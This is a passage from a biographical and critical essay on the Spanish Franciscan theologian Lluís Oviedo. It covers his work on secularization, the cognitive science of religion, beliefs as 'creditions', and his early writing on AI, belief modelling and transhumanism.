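# Lluís Oviedo, Franciscan theologian: his career and his path to writing about AI

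## His Franciscan background, teaching posts and editorial work

Lluís Oviedo Torró, born in Spain in 1958, is a Franciscan friar and Catholic theologian who teaches theological anthropology at the Pontifical University Antonianum in Rome. He has spent most of his career studying the decline of religion in Western societies and what theologians can learn from the sciences. Since 2021 he has also published on artificial intelligence, and more recently on the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Much of the debate on AI depends on assumptions about what people value, how far they can be trusted with power, and whether they have anything a machine could not replace. Theologians have argued over such assumptions for centuries. Oviedo came to them through sociology and survey data, which is unusual for a theologian, and his questions about AI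 are close to those he had long asked about modern society.

Theological anthropology is the branch of theology that studies what a human being is in relation to God. Oviedo later applies three of its doctrines to technology.

The imago Dei comes from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes humans in his image. Theologians have never agreed on what the likeness consists of. Many medieval writers identified it with reason and will, others with the task of governing the earth on God's behalf, and many twentieth-century writers with the capacity for relationship with God and other people. The choice starts to matter once machines can reason, because a machine that reasons well might seem to share the likeness if it consists of reasoning, but its skill is irrelevant if the likeness consists of a relationship that God began. On any of these readings, the doctrine bases human dignity on something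 people did not earn.

Original sin is the doctrine that something has gone wrong with humanity as a whole, before any individual does wrong. Catholics hold that this fault wounded human nature without destroying it, so people can still recognize and want the good but regularly fail to do it. A theologian who believes this will expect people to misuse good tools, because improving a tool does not correct the fault in the person using it.

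Grace is God's free help, which people can accept but cannot produce for themselves. It repairs the damage done by sin, and in the bolder strand of the doctrine it also lets humans share in God's own life, which theologians call divinization. This brings Christian teaching surprisingly close to programs for improving human beings by technical means. Both treat the present human condition as unfinished, though they disagree about who completes it.

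### The doctorate on Weber and the question it left

Little is on record about Oviedo's early years. The short biographies printed by journals and conference organizers skip from his birth to his chairs in Rome and Murcia. They don't say when he entered the Order of Friars Minor (OFM), the religious order founded by Francis of Assisi, and they don't mention a seminary or first degree. The earliest firm date after his birth is 1989, when he took his doctorate at the Pontifical Gregorian University, the Jesuit university in Rome. That date is from IxTheo's *Oviedo Torró, Lluís 1958-*, an author record in a German database of theological literature. The record also lists his 1990 book, *La teoría de la secularización en Max Weber y sus repercusiones teológicas* (Max Weber's theory of secularization and its theological repercussions).

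Secularization means the decline of religion's role in a society, or the loss of its functions to other institutions. Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of German sociology, seldom used the word as a technical term, and later sociologists assembled the theory from several lines of his work. One is about belief: modern people come to assume that they could in principle master anything by calculation, so they stop turning to spirits or sacraments to get things done. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. Another is about institutions such as the economy, the state, art and science, which each become independent of religious direction and begin to run by their own rules. *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, his best-known book, combines both ideas. Calvinists worked with ascetic discipline for religious reasons and so helped create modern capitalism, which, ironically,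 then no longer depended on their religion.

A theologian who accepts even part of this has to explain what religion is still for when hospitals heal the sick, states support the poor, schools teach and therapists console. Defending doctrine won't answer that question.

Oviedo was still answering that question more than thirty years after his doctorate. The American theologian Ted Peters put it to him in *The Public Theology of Luis Oviedo* (2023), an interview for the religion website Patheos. Oviedo conceded that religion can look almost redundant once secular means cover every apparent need. Drawing on another German sociologist, Niklas Luhmann, he answered that the function of religion is to keep open people's access to a transcendent dimension, beyond material reality. On this view, meaning, resilience and concern for others are benefits that follow from that function.

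Luhmann's move protects religion from competition with hospitals and welfare offices, since neither offers access to the transcendent. But an observer can assign religion a function without believing in it, and a false religion might perform that function as well as a true one. Peters told Oviedo that he sounded like a pragmatist. Oviedo answered that he does not skip the question of truth, but that under present conditions the credibility of the claim that Christ saves will depend on whether believers visibly live better, with more hope and more strength in adversity. Peters was only partly satisfied. He wrote in his closing comments that even if his own life turned out a failure, it might still be true that God is gracious. That seems right as a point about truth. Oviedo's claim is easier to defend as one about persuasion, and he nearly says so himself when he describes the benefits as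 a starting point from which people might go on to look for a divine source.

He also does not treat the decline of religion as inevitable. In *Cognitive Science of Religion and Faith in the West* (Szocik and Oviedo 2023), an interview by the philosopher Konrad Szocik, Oviedo said that he had followed this decline in the West for more than thirty years and that Christian faith persists in unexpected places. On a visit to Oxford, he had seen full churches of several confessions. His explanation is that custom no longer pressures people to attend, so those who come do so freely, and he described them as younger, better educated and more urban. Full churches in a university town are weak evidence of revival, though, since a long decline would also be expected to leave a small, committed minority.

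His other books stay close to the theme. *La secularización como problema* (Secularization as a problem) offers, according to its subtitle, contributions to the analysis of relations between Christian faith and the modern world. *La fe cristiana ante los nuevos desafíos sociales* (The Christian faith and the new social challenges) deals with tensions and responses. *Altruismo y caridad* (Altruism and charity), subtitled an interdisciplinary essay in anthropology, probably belongs to the same theme. Biologists and psychologists use "altruism" for help that puts the helper at a disadvantage, while "charity" is the Christian word for love of God and neighbor, which theologians trace to grace. If evolution or upbringing fully accounts for altruism, a theologian has to explain what charity adds, which is a smaller version of Weber's question.

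Oviedo also applied sociology to his own order. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists a 2007 article on the present and future of the Franciscans in a secularized environment, and one from 2009 on the order eight hundred years after its beginnings, whose Spanish title translates in part as "between decline and stimuli of vitality". Cataloguers at IxTheo have tagged ten of his titles with "secularization" and one with "artificial intelligence". He remains interested in secularization. In *Can Theology Save the Academy?*, Oviedo (2025) asks how far universities' troubles stem from their secularization, and proposes a more active role for theologians in giving students meaning, purpose and hope.

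### Rome and Murcia

Oviedo is, or was until recently, full professor of theological anthropology at the Antonianum and invited professor of fundamental theology, the study of what makes Christian faith credible, at the Theological Institute of Murcia in southeastern Spain. The institute belongs to the Franciscans and, according to its journal, Carthaginensia, is a center attached to the Antonianum's faculty of theology.

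Oviedo must have begun teaching by about 1994. *Profesorado*, a staffing file that Spain's education ministry keeps for Murcia's master's degree in theology, lists him among the teachers assigned in 2009, with more than fifteen years of teaching experience. It gives the Antonianum as his home institution and the sociology of religion as his research area. It also describes three projects he was working on. For one, he was collecting more than 400 student cases in Murcia as a first step toward a "universal religious grammar". Another concerned attempts to explain religion in natural terms. The third was on theological replies to what he identified as the main objections to Christian faith, secularization and the impact of science.

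It is less certain whether he still holds both posts in 2026. PhilPeople lists him as a professor at the Antonianum, alongside an article on natural disasters he published in 2026, but such directories are often slow to record retirements. The Murcia post is hard to confirm after 2023, when Szocik's interview mentioned it. Studia Humana's undated author page, *Lluis Oviedo*, lists the same two posts and credits him with about 190 academic papers. His printed biographies don't mention the Gregorian as a regular employer or as a place where he teaches as a visitor.

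### Science and theology in Catholic countries

A theologian in Rome or Murcia who wants his colleagues to read scientists faces a difficult task. Oviedo and Garre (2015) describe the difficulty at length for Italy, Spain and Portugal in *The Interaction between Religion and Science in Catholic Southern Europe*. Alvaro Garre was then a doctoral researcher in Murcia. The article appeared in the fiftieth volume of *Zygon*, an American journal of religion and science that dates from 1966, as part of a series of surveys from around the world.

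Oviedo and Garre begin their account in 1879, when the encyclical *Aeterni Patris* made the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas the standard for Catholic higher education. Catholics grew confident that Aquinas had settled the relations between faith and reason in the thirteenth century. The Galileo affair had made the Vatican wary of open conflict, so Church authorities discouraged theologians from taking up Darwin's theory but avoided solemnly condemning it. Oviedo and Garre write that Pius XII accepted evolutionary arguments in 1950 with few caveats. That is a generous reading, since his encyclical permitted inquiry into evolution without endorsing it. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council went further and spoke well of science and technology.

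Most theologians did not follow. They said that science deals with penultimate things and theology with ultimate ones, and that each could leave the other alone. Also, into the 1980s the Church in these countries saw Marxists and militant atheists as its main opponents, and hardly anyone counted scientists among them.

Oviedo and Garre think that the truce was a mistake. They cite studies following Weber that link higher levels of scientific education with religious decline, and they observe that theologians who kept their distance from science did not stop the losses. That is a fair observation, but it doesn't show that more dialogue would have kept anyone in church, since wealth and city life tend to rise along with schooling and could also explain the decline. They also recognize that engaging with science creates pastoral problems. Older and less educated Catholics mostly prefer to leave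 science alone, while younger and better educated ones find the doctrines outdated as preachers present them, so a priest who updates his teaching for the younger group may unsettle the older one.

*Spain*, a report by the Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR, covers a 2004 congress in Barcelona held by the European Society for the Study of Science and Theology (ESSSAT). According to the report, the organizers attributed the lack of contact between theologians and scientists to the layout of the universities. In Spain, Italy and France, faculties of theology lie outside the state system, so the two groups do not meet day to day. Oviedo and Garre blame method instead, because continental theologians had trained in philosophies that made no use of empirical evidence and never learned to look for it. Both explanations can be true, but one observation in their article favors the second. Even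 on prestigious Catholic campuses, where theologians worked close to science departments, they avoided the scientists.

Work on science and theology in Italy and Spain had begun to grow by 2015. Italian admirers of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French Jesuit who tried to join evolution to Christian doctrine, had founded an association in Turin in 1964, and his Spanish admirers founded theirs in 2013. At least five of the Roman universities had hosted research programs on science and faith. The Antonianum had one on what makes humans distinctive, with money from the Templeton Foundation, an American funder of such work. Yet almost everyone Oviedo and Garre name in Spain was a scientist or philosopher first. The priest Mariano Artigas had doctorates in physics and philosophy, and the Jesuit Manuel García Doncel was a particle physicist. Oviedo is an exception, and his own survey mentions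 him briefly as a teacher of courses on science and theology. The handbooks in his own subject were among the books that disappointed him, and most of them left out scientific work on human origins, evil, freedom and love.

### The editor

Much of Oviedo's work on this has been as an editor. ESSSAT holds a conference every two years, and the Antonianum co-sponsored the one in Assisi and Perugia in 2014. Since 2008 Oviedo has edited the society's quarterly bulletin, *ESSSAT News & Reviews*, a digest of new books for people who cannot keep up with every field. He asks contributors to write for readers who are mostly not specialists and not native speakers of English. According to the reprint list at INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science, the bulletin became *Reviews in Science, Religion and Theology* in 2022. ESSSAT now publishes it jointly with the International Society for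 Science and Religion (ISSR), a scholarly society based in Cambridge, and ESSSAT's page for the publication still lists Oviedo as editor.

His largest editorial project is the four-volume *Encyclopedia of Sciences and Religions* (Runehov and Oviedo, 2013), which began with uncertainty about which disciplines take part in the debate between science and religion. He and Anne Runehov asked a representative of each discipline and each religious tradition the same set of questions, including how their discipline relates to the debate. Several answered that theirs had nothing to do with it, and the editors kept those entries. The common format lets a reader compare two sciences on the same point and see where they agree, conflict or lack interest. Oviedo also edits Springer's book series New Approaches to the Scientific Study of Religion, according to ECLAS's *The first conference's keynote speaker*,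 which introduces him to a conference on pain and suffering.

All this activity could turn science and religion into a separate field, with its own specialists and hardly any contact with what ordinary theology students learn, a risk he and Garre had pointed out in 2015. Oviedo (2024) describes "Science, Religion and Theology" as a sub-discipline with specialized journals, book series and courses. He welcomes this development, which he helped bring about, but his description also fits the niche he had hoped to avoid. In the interview with Szocik a year earlier, he had complained that fellow theologians still largely ignored the new research on religion.

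Oviedo also took up AI as editor of the bulletin, before he published his first articles on it. The main review in the September 2020 issue (ESSSAT, 2020) dealt with gene editing, and his editorial asked whom a theologian's judgment on a new technology is supposed to help. He wrote that churches need expert guidance, and that scientists may well resent questions from outsiders, though some might welcome them from people less blinded by immediate interests. He then wrote that AI was a field it would be "a big mistake to neglect". For the same issue he reviewed *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. Other contributors to the bulletin have since reviewed Ilia Delio's *Re-Enchanting the Earth: Why AI Needs Religion* and two books by the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the ethics and governance of AI.

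## His work on the scientific study of religion, from cognition to well-being

As an editor, Oviedo wanted theologians to read more science. In his own research, he took up the cognitive science of religion, the science theologians had most reason to find awkward because its practitioners treat belief in gods as a product of ordinary mental processes.

The cognitive science of religion took shape in the 1990s. Its central idea, as the Emory University philosopher Robert McCauley, one of its founders, states it in *Recent Trends in the Cognitive Science of Religion* (2020), is that religious thinking does not differ in kind from other human thinking. Much of it is implicit, meaning fast, automatic and hidden from the person doing it, so researchers don't treat believers' own explanations of why they believe as final.

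In a well-known example, a person hears a noise in the grass that might be the wind or a predator. Running from the wind wastes a little energy, but ignoring a predator can be fatal. If the second mistake is a hundred times as harmful as the first, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a hundred, even when most alarms are false. So evolution should have left humans quick to suspect an agent, a being that acts on purpose, on thin evidence. Justin Barrett, another early researcher in the field, called this tendency the hyperactive agent detection device.

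In *Religion, Scientific Study of* (2019), an entry for the online encyclopedia INTERS, Oviedo explains how belief in gods might arise from people's tendency to assume that someone caused an event. People also have what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want and feel. When a storm flattens the crops, the first tendency leads people to suspect that an unseen being caused it, and theory of mind leads them to suppose that the being is angry. Another tendency helps the idea spread. According to the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, people easily remember and pass on concepts that are mostly ordinary but break an expectation or two, such as a person who never dies.

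Researchers disagree about whether religion evolved because it helped people survive. Adaptationists think it did, for instance because costly rituals show who is really committed to the group and discourage freeloaders. By-product theorists such as Boyer think religion is a side effect of mental habits that evolved for other purposes.

These habits would produce belief in gods whether or not any existed. This is a problem for theologians because it means that nearly every society having believed in gods is poor evidence for God. Barrett thinks such tendencies can still support genuine faith, since a God who wanted people to believe might well have given them minds prone to belief. But that reply only shows that the theory is compatible with God, and an atheist can accept the theory just as easily.

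### Who may speak about human nature

Oviedo came to this problem through a wider dispute, which he described in *Is Christian Theology Well Suited to Enter the Discussion* (2006). Philosophers and other humanists were protesting against biologists and cognitive scientists, whom they accused of reducing people to animals or information processors. Few theologians had joined the protest, and he complained that those who specialized in science too often took the scientists' results for granted.

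He argued both sides of whether theologians should engage with science, as medieval scholastics did. The case for staying out came mainly from Luhmann, who divided modern society into systems such as science, politics, the economy and religion, each with its own code. The code of science is truth and ignorance, and on this view a theologian has no standing to correct scientists. Theologians would still have work to do, because anyone who focuses on one part of reality neglects others, so scientific progress increases what is left unexamined. For engagement, Oviedo pointed out that scientists were already making claims about religion and the meaning of human action, and that theologians could hardly stay neutral by keeping quiet. He favored engagement, but warned that nobody can fully defend the tradition and also be fully accepted by scientists. Although he was a professor at a Roman university,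 he thought the metaphysics of Aristotle and Aquinas was one of the first things theologians might give up.

Gregory Peterson, who taught philosophy and religion at South Dakota State University, broadly agreed but thought Oviedo had misidentified the two camps. In *Theology and the Science Wars* (2006), he noted that Daniel Dennett, perhaps the most prominent American advocate of the biological and computational view, was a philosopher, and that two anthropologists and a psychologist had edited the book that made evolutionary psychology famous. The quarrel was over how much of a worldview anyone can build on the science. Peterson also expected secular scholars to ask whose theology should be part of the discussion, since Muslims, Hindus and Jews have theologies too. He suggested starting with theological questions, such as whether the universe has a purpose, before bringing in any one tradition's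 answers.

Oviedo dealt briskly with the cognitive science of religion, arguing that anyone who discredits religion by describing its biological roots commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin. That objection works against the crude version of the argument, but a careful skeptic can avoid the fallacy by claiming only that a process which produces belief regardless of the facts gives nobody a reason to believe.

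Vítor Westhelle, a Lutheran theologian in Chicago, reversed Oviedo's question. In *Are Science and Humanism Suited to Enter the Ancient Quest* (2006), he asked whether scientists and humanists could deal with the human condition at its worst, which theologians call sin. He also distrusted the humanists' search for a pure human essence. He preferred to speak of hybrids, because people live with pacemakers and pig tissue and look for cancer cures in genetically altered mice. He drew on the American theologian Philip Hefner, who calls humans "created co-creators" who share in God's work of creating. On this reading, even a cyborg, part organism and part machine, can belong to the image of God.

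Oviedo answered both in *Struggling to Keep Faithful* (2006). He explained that he used "humanist" for anyone who sees a break between human beings and the rest of nature. He admitted that this allows a subtle form of dualism, the belief in two kinds of reality, which hardly any theologian now wants to defend. He also admitted that the dividing line runs through theology itself. He told Westhelle that if theologians cross every boundary, nobody will be able to recognize the Christian message of salvation. He wanted theology to be an independent third party, free to ally with scientists or humanists and to criticize both.

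His answer to Peterson about religious diversity was weaker. He observed that good science is plural too, and that theologians should learn from scientists how to correct themselves. But rival scientists share tests that can eliminate some of their theories, and it is hard to see what would do that for rival theologies. Oviedo suggested trying different models and seeing afterwards which fared best. He later defended Christianity in much the same way.

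### The test of prediction

In *Is a Complete Biocognitive Account of Religion Feasible?* (March 2008), Oviedo set three conditions for a satisfactory scientific explanation of religion. It should be able to predict how religion evolves, give enough evidence for each of its claims, and do better than the available alternatives, including descriptions of what religion means to believers. He thought that researchers in the new field had made real progress on the unconscious side of religion but had much less to offer on conscious reflection, radical conversion and the traditions from which people learn their faith.

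The first condition is very demanding. Biologists can explain the beaks of finches without knowing what finches will look like in ten thousand years, and linguists can't predict how English will change. Oviedo gave the reason a few months later in *Steps toward a Cognitive Science of Religion* (2008), his report on a conference in Tampa, Florida. He asked researchers to allow for contingency, the unpredictable element in human affairs, and to settle for describing patterns instead of seeking a general theory. If he is right about contingency, nobody can pass his test, including sociologists and theologians.

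A fairer test would use predictions about particular people under stated conditions, and researchers have made some. McCauley suggested that if autistic people have difficulty working out what others think, they should also struggle with some religious ideas, since religion involves dealing with the minds of gods. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues then found that autistic people were less likely to be religious at all. Only some later studies found the same. McCauley keeps his original, weaker claim and, citing a 2017 paper by Ekblad and Oviedo, allows that autistic people's religiosity may simply be different.

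Oviedo's reply to the by-product theorists is stronger than his test. The philosopher David Papineau holds that theoretical reasoning is itself a by-product of two older abilities, understanding minds and fitting means to ends, yet nobody concludes that theoretical reasoning is useless. A trait can start as an accident and become central to human life, so "by-product" does not imply "worthless". The argument does less to show that religious beliefs are true. Oviedo remarks that physicists also accept counterintuitive things like dark matter, but they infer it from measurements, and believers have no comparable check on their ideas about God.

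He also compared religion to music and love. Someone could know everything about how the brain processes a Mozart symphony and still not have heard it, and a complete account of the mechanisms of romantic love would not end love. The comparison shows that an explanation need not replace an experience. But skeptics dispute that God exists, whereas lovers rarely doubt the existence of the person they love.

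Oviedo's solution was to allow two uses of the same findings. A scientist can place them in a value-neutral picture of human behavior, and a theologian can see the same mental structures as the means by which people reach God. He argued that neither side can claim the better reading, because no higher standpoint exists from which to rank them. This protects theologians from refutation by psychology, but it also prevents them from citing psychology as proof.

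In the Tampa report, Oviedo also complained that researchers studied how minds process ideas of gods but said little about what believers take God to be like, and that the "religion" in their theories seemed far from worship in a lively congregation. The researchers could answer that they do study content in their own way. At the same conference, Barrett presented a six-step method for scoring religious concepts by how far they depart from ordinary expectations, and tried it on four tales from ancient cultures. But scoring concepts this way is still very different from studying a doctrine of God, and Oviedo concluded that the field needs to work with academic theologians.

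### Religion as a language

By 2015 Oviedo thought the field relied on an outdated picture of human beings. In *Religion as a Language* (2015), he traced its main theories to the reductive psychology and biology of the 1990s. He argued that students of human nature had since given more weight to consciousness, symbols, culture, language and meaning, which he thinks together distinguish humans from other animals. He likened the standard theories of religion to Flatland, an imaginary two-dimensional world that can be instructive to work in as long as nobody mistakes it for the real one.

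Oviedo even found an ally in the atheist Raymond Tallis, a critic of biological explanations of human behavior. Tallis objects to naturalizing religion because he considers it one of the most extraordinary expressions of what makes people human. But distinctively human abilities can still have natural explanations, and some of the researchers Oviedo cites offer them. Michael Tomasello, for example, explains such abilities through cooperation and social interaction.

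Oviedo proposed studying religion as a specialized language, with a vocabulary of contrasting terms, such as God and world or life and death, and rules for combining them. A believer can begin with "God exists" and add that God loves humans, that they must obey him, that he can punish them and that he forgives. Different combinations produce different churches. Like a spoken language, religion requires suitable mental capacities, but people learn a particular religion from their community. Oviedo also expected some combinations to be impossible, as some grammars are. This idea is close to the "universal religious grammar" of his Murcia project.

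This brings back much of what the by-product theorists leave out, but it is not yet a testable theory. A linguist can test a proposed rule by asking native speakers whether a sentence that breaks it sounds wrong. Oviedo doesn't describe a religion that his grammar forbids, so it's hard to know what would count against it. Also, a religion could follow the grammar and still make false claims, just as a grammatical sentence can be false.

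Oviedo reviewed the wider criticism of the field in a 2018 chapter on its explanatory limits. His 2019 INTERS entry groups the objections under theory, evidence and neglected aspects of religion. The objections about evidence are the easiest to judge. In the 1980s Michael Persinger proposed that electromagnetic pulses to the brain could trigger religious experiences, but other researchers had difficulty replicating his results. Early experiments linked analytical thinking to weaker faith, but later ones by Miguel Farias and colleagues called that link into question. Such failures weaken the specific claims tested, while others, such as agency detection, have to be judged on their own evidence.

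### The 2020 symposium

Two years after the chapter, Oviedo organized a symposium in *Zygon* on where the field should go next, with both defenders and critics. McCauley gave the fullest defense. He calls those who insist that science will always miss some decisive feature of religion "protectionists." He agrees that science misses things, because every scientific explanation is selective, but replies that explaining part of religion is still explaining something. He adds that objections alone never overturn a successful theory, so critics need a rival theory that does about as well.

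This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation, but it applies only partly to Oviedo, who accepts that scientists must study a few variables at a time. He objects to the claim that a partial explanation explains religion away. McCauley agrees with him, because he denies that the field's findings show whether religious claims are true. They still disagree about how much the conscious side of religion matters. If people's reflections change what they believe and do, some predictions of a theory built on unconscious habits will be wrong, and experiments can look for those errors.

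Connor Wood, a younger scholar, extended the approach to ritual. According to Oviedo's introduction, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Suggestions for a Renewed Program* (2020), Wood argued for joining cognitive and evolutionary explanations and described rituals as sources of both social stability and renewal. A theory that gives rituals two opposite effects can fit any outcome unless it can predict which rituals have which effect.

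Konrad Szocik, who later interviewed Oviedo, criticized the field's reconstructions of how the mind evolved. He rejected the assumption that evolution shaped human cognition only or mainly in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. He also thought some parts of religion might be adaptive. A by-product theorist can accept a longer timescale and reply that a present benefit doesn't show what a trait evolved for.

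In *Religious Belief as Acquired Second Nature* (2020), Hans Van Eyghen drew on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects itself when it is wrong. If the theory is right, he argued, there is little reason to expect special mechanisms for religious belief or a fixed proneness to it, and culture can play a larger part. But some religious ideas recur across cultures, which is a difficulty for this view. In Tampa, the psychologist Claire Cooper had discussed evidence that people, whatever their explicit religious beliefs, judge memories to be good evidence of who a reborn person used to be.

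The most theological objection came from Léon Turner, in *Isolating the Individual* (2020). He argued that researchers in the field usually picture the mind as a self-contained processor, and relationships as things that happen to it. Many Christian theologians hold that relationships partly constitute a person, so that an individual apart from them is an abstraction. This difference matters to anyone who understands the imago Dei in terms of relationship. Turner conceded that researchers who want to explain the origins of religion have no particular reason to settle what a person is.

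Oviedo regretted that the contributors had no chance to debate one another. His introduction was more favorable to the field than his earlier articles, and he suggested that researchers could best answer the critics by continuing to produce new research. He wanted further work on topics including emotion and belief in general.

### Creditions and coping

He was already involved in one such study of belief. Hans-Ferdinand Angel, a theologian at the University of Graz in Austria, introduced the word "credition" for the process of believing, as distinct from the belief it produces. Angel chose a word that resembles "cognition" and "emotion" because he thinks believing is just as basic. He and the neurologist Rüdiger Seitz describe how people perceive something, give it personal value and so form a conviction that guides their actions. The process is broadly the same whether someone trusts a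 bridge, a friend or God. Oviedo helped edit a 2017 collection of the group's work.

The model of creditions suits Oviedo because it includes the emotions and values he found missing elsewhere. It also makes religious belief look less peculiar, since everyone believes things all day. But because the model covers everyday beliefs as well as belief in God, it can't by itself show what is special about faith. It also applies equally to true and false beliefs.

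His interest in what beliefs do for people goes back at least to the March 2008 article. He ended it by comparing the study of religion with cognitive therapy, in which a therapist helps patients replace distorted ideas with ones that let them cope. He suggested that researchers could ask which religious ideas are distorted and which help people cope, and that they should draw on studies of religious coping, meaning the use of faith, prayer or religious community to deal with hardship. He acknowledged that religion can also cause great suffering.

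In 2022 he and several colleagues published a survey of how refugees from the war in Ukraine coped and how resilient they were. Refugees are an important group for this research because they have often lost the homes, jobs and neighbors that usually help people through a crisis. But a survey of people who have already fled can't show whether faith made them resilient or whether resilient people were better at keeping their faith. Practical help from a parish may also account for some of the benefit that people credit to prayer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same refugees over time and compare believers with nonbelievers who had as much support.

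### From well-being to credibility

Oviedo draws on research of this kind in his 2022 book on the credibility of Christianity and a 2024 article on fundamental theology, where he argues that the benefits of faith support its credibility. The argument has some force because most Christians expect salvation to make some difference in this life. Evidence that believers have no more hope or endurance than anyone else would cast some doubt on that expectation.

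Peters's objection that usefulness is not truth applies here, and so does Oviedo's reply that he is speaking of credibility. Oviedo's earlier writing helps to explain why Peters called him a pragmatist. In the 2006 essay he wrote that some disagreements could be settled only by a pragmatic process that decides "the truth and value of theories" by their effects in real life, which is close to the view Peters was attacking. In 2008 he was more careful, and hoped that a pragmatic approach would keep people from deciding too hastily whether religion is true.

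The careful version of the argument partly succeeds. If a lack of benefits would count against Christianity, their presence must count at least a little in its favor. How much depends on how likely the same benefits would be if Christianity were false, and the cognitive science of religion, which Oviedo has long studied, weakens his case here. Adaptationists expect religions in general to calm anxiety and hold groups together whether or not God exists, so evidence of well-being hardly favors Christianity over Islam or Buddhism. Peterson's warning about the genetic fallacy also applies in reverse, since good effects can't prove a belief any more than humble origins can refute it. The surveys can still give a doubter who assumes that faith is harmful or useless a reason to look at it again.

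## His first writing on AI and transhumanism, 2021–2022

Oviedo came to AI through his research on believing. The creditions group had described belief as a process with distinct functions, which a programmer might try to model. In 2020 he and Sara Lumbreras, who works at a technology research institute at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, compared beliefs to complex systems, whose behavior is hard to predict even when their parts are simple. In 2021 they and Andrea Vestrucci of the Graduate Theological Union in California asked whether AI could help explain how people form, hold and revise beliefs.

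He wrote that article, and two more that he published alone in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. He mostly used "AI" to mean programs that recognize patterns, make predictions or search for proofs.

### Could a machine believe?

In *Can AI Help Us to Understand Belief?*, Vestrucci, Lumbreras and Oviedo (2021) compare six models of believing, two of which divide the process into parts. In Angel and Seitz's model of creditions, people fit a new perception into what they already think, keep the belief stable as circumstances change, regulate the interplay of thought and emotion, and let the belief guide their actions. Connors and Halligan, who drew on studies of delusion, propose five stages. For example, when a neighbor walks past without a greeting, a person first has a vague idea that something is wrong, then looks for a meaning, tests a candidate such as "she is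 angry with me" against their other beliefs, accepts it, and interprets everything she does accordingly.

Two other models treat beliefs as a network. Castillo and colleagues compare beliefs to ecosystems whose parts sustain one another, so contrary evidence isn't enough to remove a belief that is still useful to the whole. Lumbreras and Oviedo add that it takes more information to change a belief than to confirm it, but that in a crisis one change can spread to many others. For instance, someone who has lost trust in a priest might keep every doctrine for years and then drop most of them in a month.

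The last two models are closer to religion. Aaron Smith's draws on studies of conversion and combines a "computation" step, in which the mind makes inferences, with personal commitment and social rewards. Steve Donaldson defines faith broadly, as assigning a probability to an event or to the existence of something. Vestrucci and colleagues conclude that computation may be part of believing but can't be all of it. They don't test the six models against one another, so it is unclear which predicts best.

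They imagine a "believing machine" to find out what computation leaves out. It would pick out relevant information, calculate the most probable conclusion, and revise its beliefs in response to feedback. People may do all of this too, but a person who believes in gender equality will live differently because of it, while nothing would be at stake for the machine. Here the article relies on Brian Cantwell Smith, whose book Oviedo had reviewed in 2020. Cantwell Smith separates reckoning, the calculation that computers do, from judgment, which depends on values and on telling what is real from what only appears real. The article also assumes that people would have to label the machine's data. That was only partly true by 2021, since language models such as GPT-3 had already learned from unlabeled text.

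The point about commitment is stronger, but it is mainly an objection to the idea that a machine could be a believer. A machine with no commitments could still predict how committed people behave, and the article accepts that such a machine would be useful for research.

The most technical part of the article is about doxastic logic, the logic of belief. Its basic formula, Bₐp, means "person a believes p". The formula Bₐp → BₐBₐp means that if a believes p, then a also believes that they believe it. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can work out what follows from a set of beliefs written in this notation and sometimes whether the beliefs conflict.

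Researchers had already used such programs on arguments for God's existence. Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God is the greatest being anyone can conceive, and that such a being must exist because existing in reality is greater than existing only in the mind. Oppenheimer and Zalta gave a formal version of this argument to the program Prover9, which found a proof with fewer premises than theirs. Christoph Benzmüller's work on a related argument by the logician Kurt Gödel also produced a simpler version.

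Vestrucci and colleagues write that such programs can calculate how probable a belief is, which overstates what most of them do. A prover can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true, and many people who reject Anselm's argument deny that existing makes a thing greater. The shorter proof is still useful because critics can see from it which premises they have to dispute. The article also cites a program that does assign degrees of plausibility by comparing sets of possible worlds, but somebody has to decide which worlds to include.

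Religious beliefs are the hardest case, because believers think that God transcends the physical world and gives meaning to their lives. A program can treat God as an abstract object, as Prover9 did. The article argues that if God is beyond language, then either nobody can formulate the belief, which makes it void, or believers can at least say that God marks the limit of language, and a logician can formalize that sentence. This argument is too quick, because many mystics trust a God they say they can't describe, and a formula stating that something is indescribable captures very little of that trust. The article's other suggestion, to model how faith changes people's decisions, is more promising and closer to Oviedo's research on coping. The article leaves open whether an algorithm could ever capture religious belief.

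Lumbreras continued this work alone in *The Synergies Between Understanding Belief Formation and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), comparing creditions to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The program must balance trying new moves against repeating those that work, and she suggests that people differ in how they balance new beliefs against old ones.

### Human enhancement under three doctrines

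Transhumanism is the program of using technology to move human beings beyond their biological limits, including aging and, for its boldest supporters, death. Oviedo's article on the subject, *La teología ante el transhumanismo* (Theology in the face of transhumanism), goes back to a conference at Comillas in May 2019, but the Spanish philosophy journal *Pensamiento* didn't publish it until 2022. Oviedo (2022) starts from what he calls a more positive and less fantastic sense of the word, meaning attempts to improve human nature. This makes his task easier, since a drug that sharpens memory is less alarming than a plan to upload minds to computers. He then considers the imago Dei, original sin and grace in turn, and finds that each gives reasons both for and against enhancement.

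His simplest argument from the imago Dei is that if people resemble God in being free and rational, anything that makes them freer and more rational makes them more like God. He also cites recent readings of Aquinas that define human nature partly by its goal, which is perfection. If human nature has always been evolving, as most theologians now accept, technical improvement could be the next stage. Another argument draws on the idea of created co-creators, which Hefner set out in his 1993 book *The Human Factor*. In Hefner's view, God gave people the ability to create, so they may carry creation beyond its present state, and Oviedo sees no difficulty in extending this to their own bodies. He concedes that a less charitable reader could see in Hefner's idea the biblical license to conquer the earth, which the historian Lynn White blamed for ecological damage.

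On the other side, the image of God suggests that a person is an integrated whole, while enhancers treat a person as a set of replaceable parts. Christians who think the body is essential to who someone is have reason not to treat it as raw material. If people resemble God through their relationships, they should be suspicious of improvements that mostly serve individuals. Oviedo accepts that the first two objections lose their force when doctors are treating a disease or disability.

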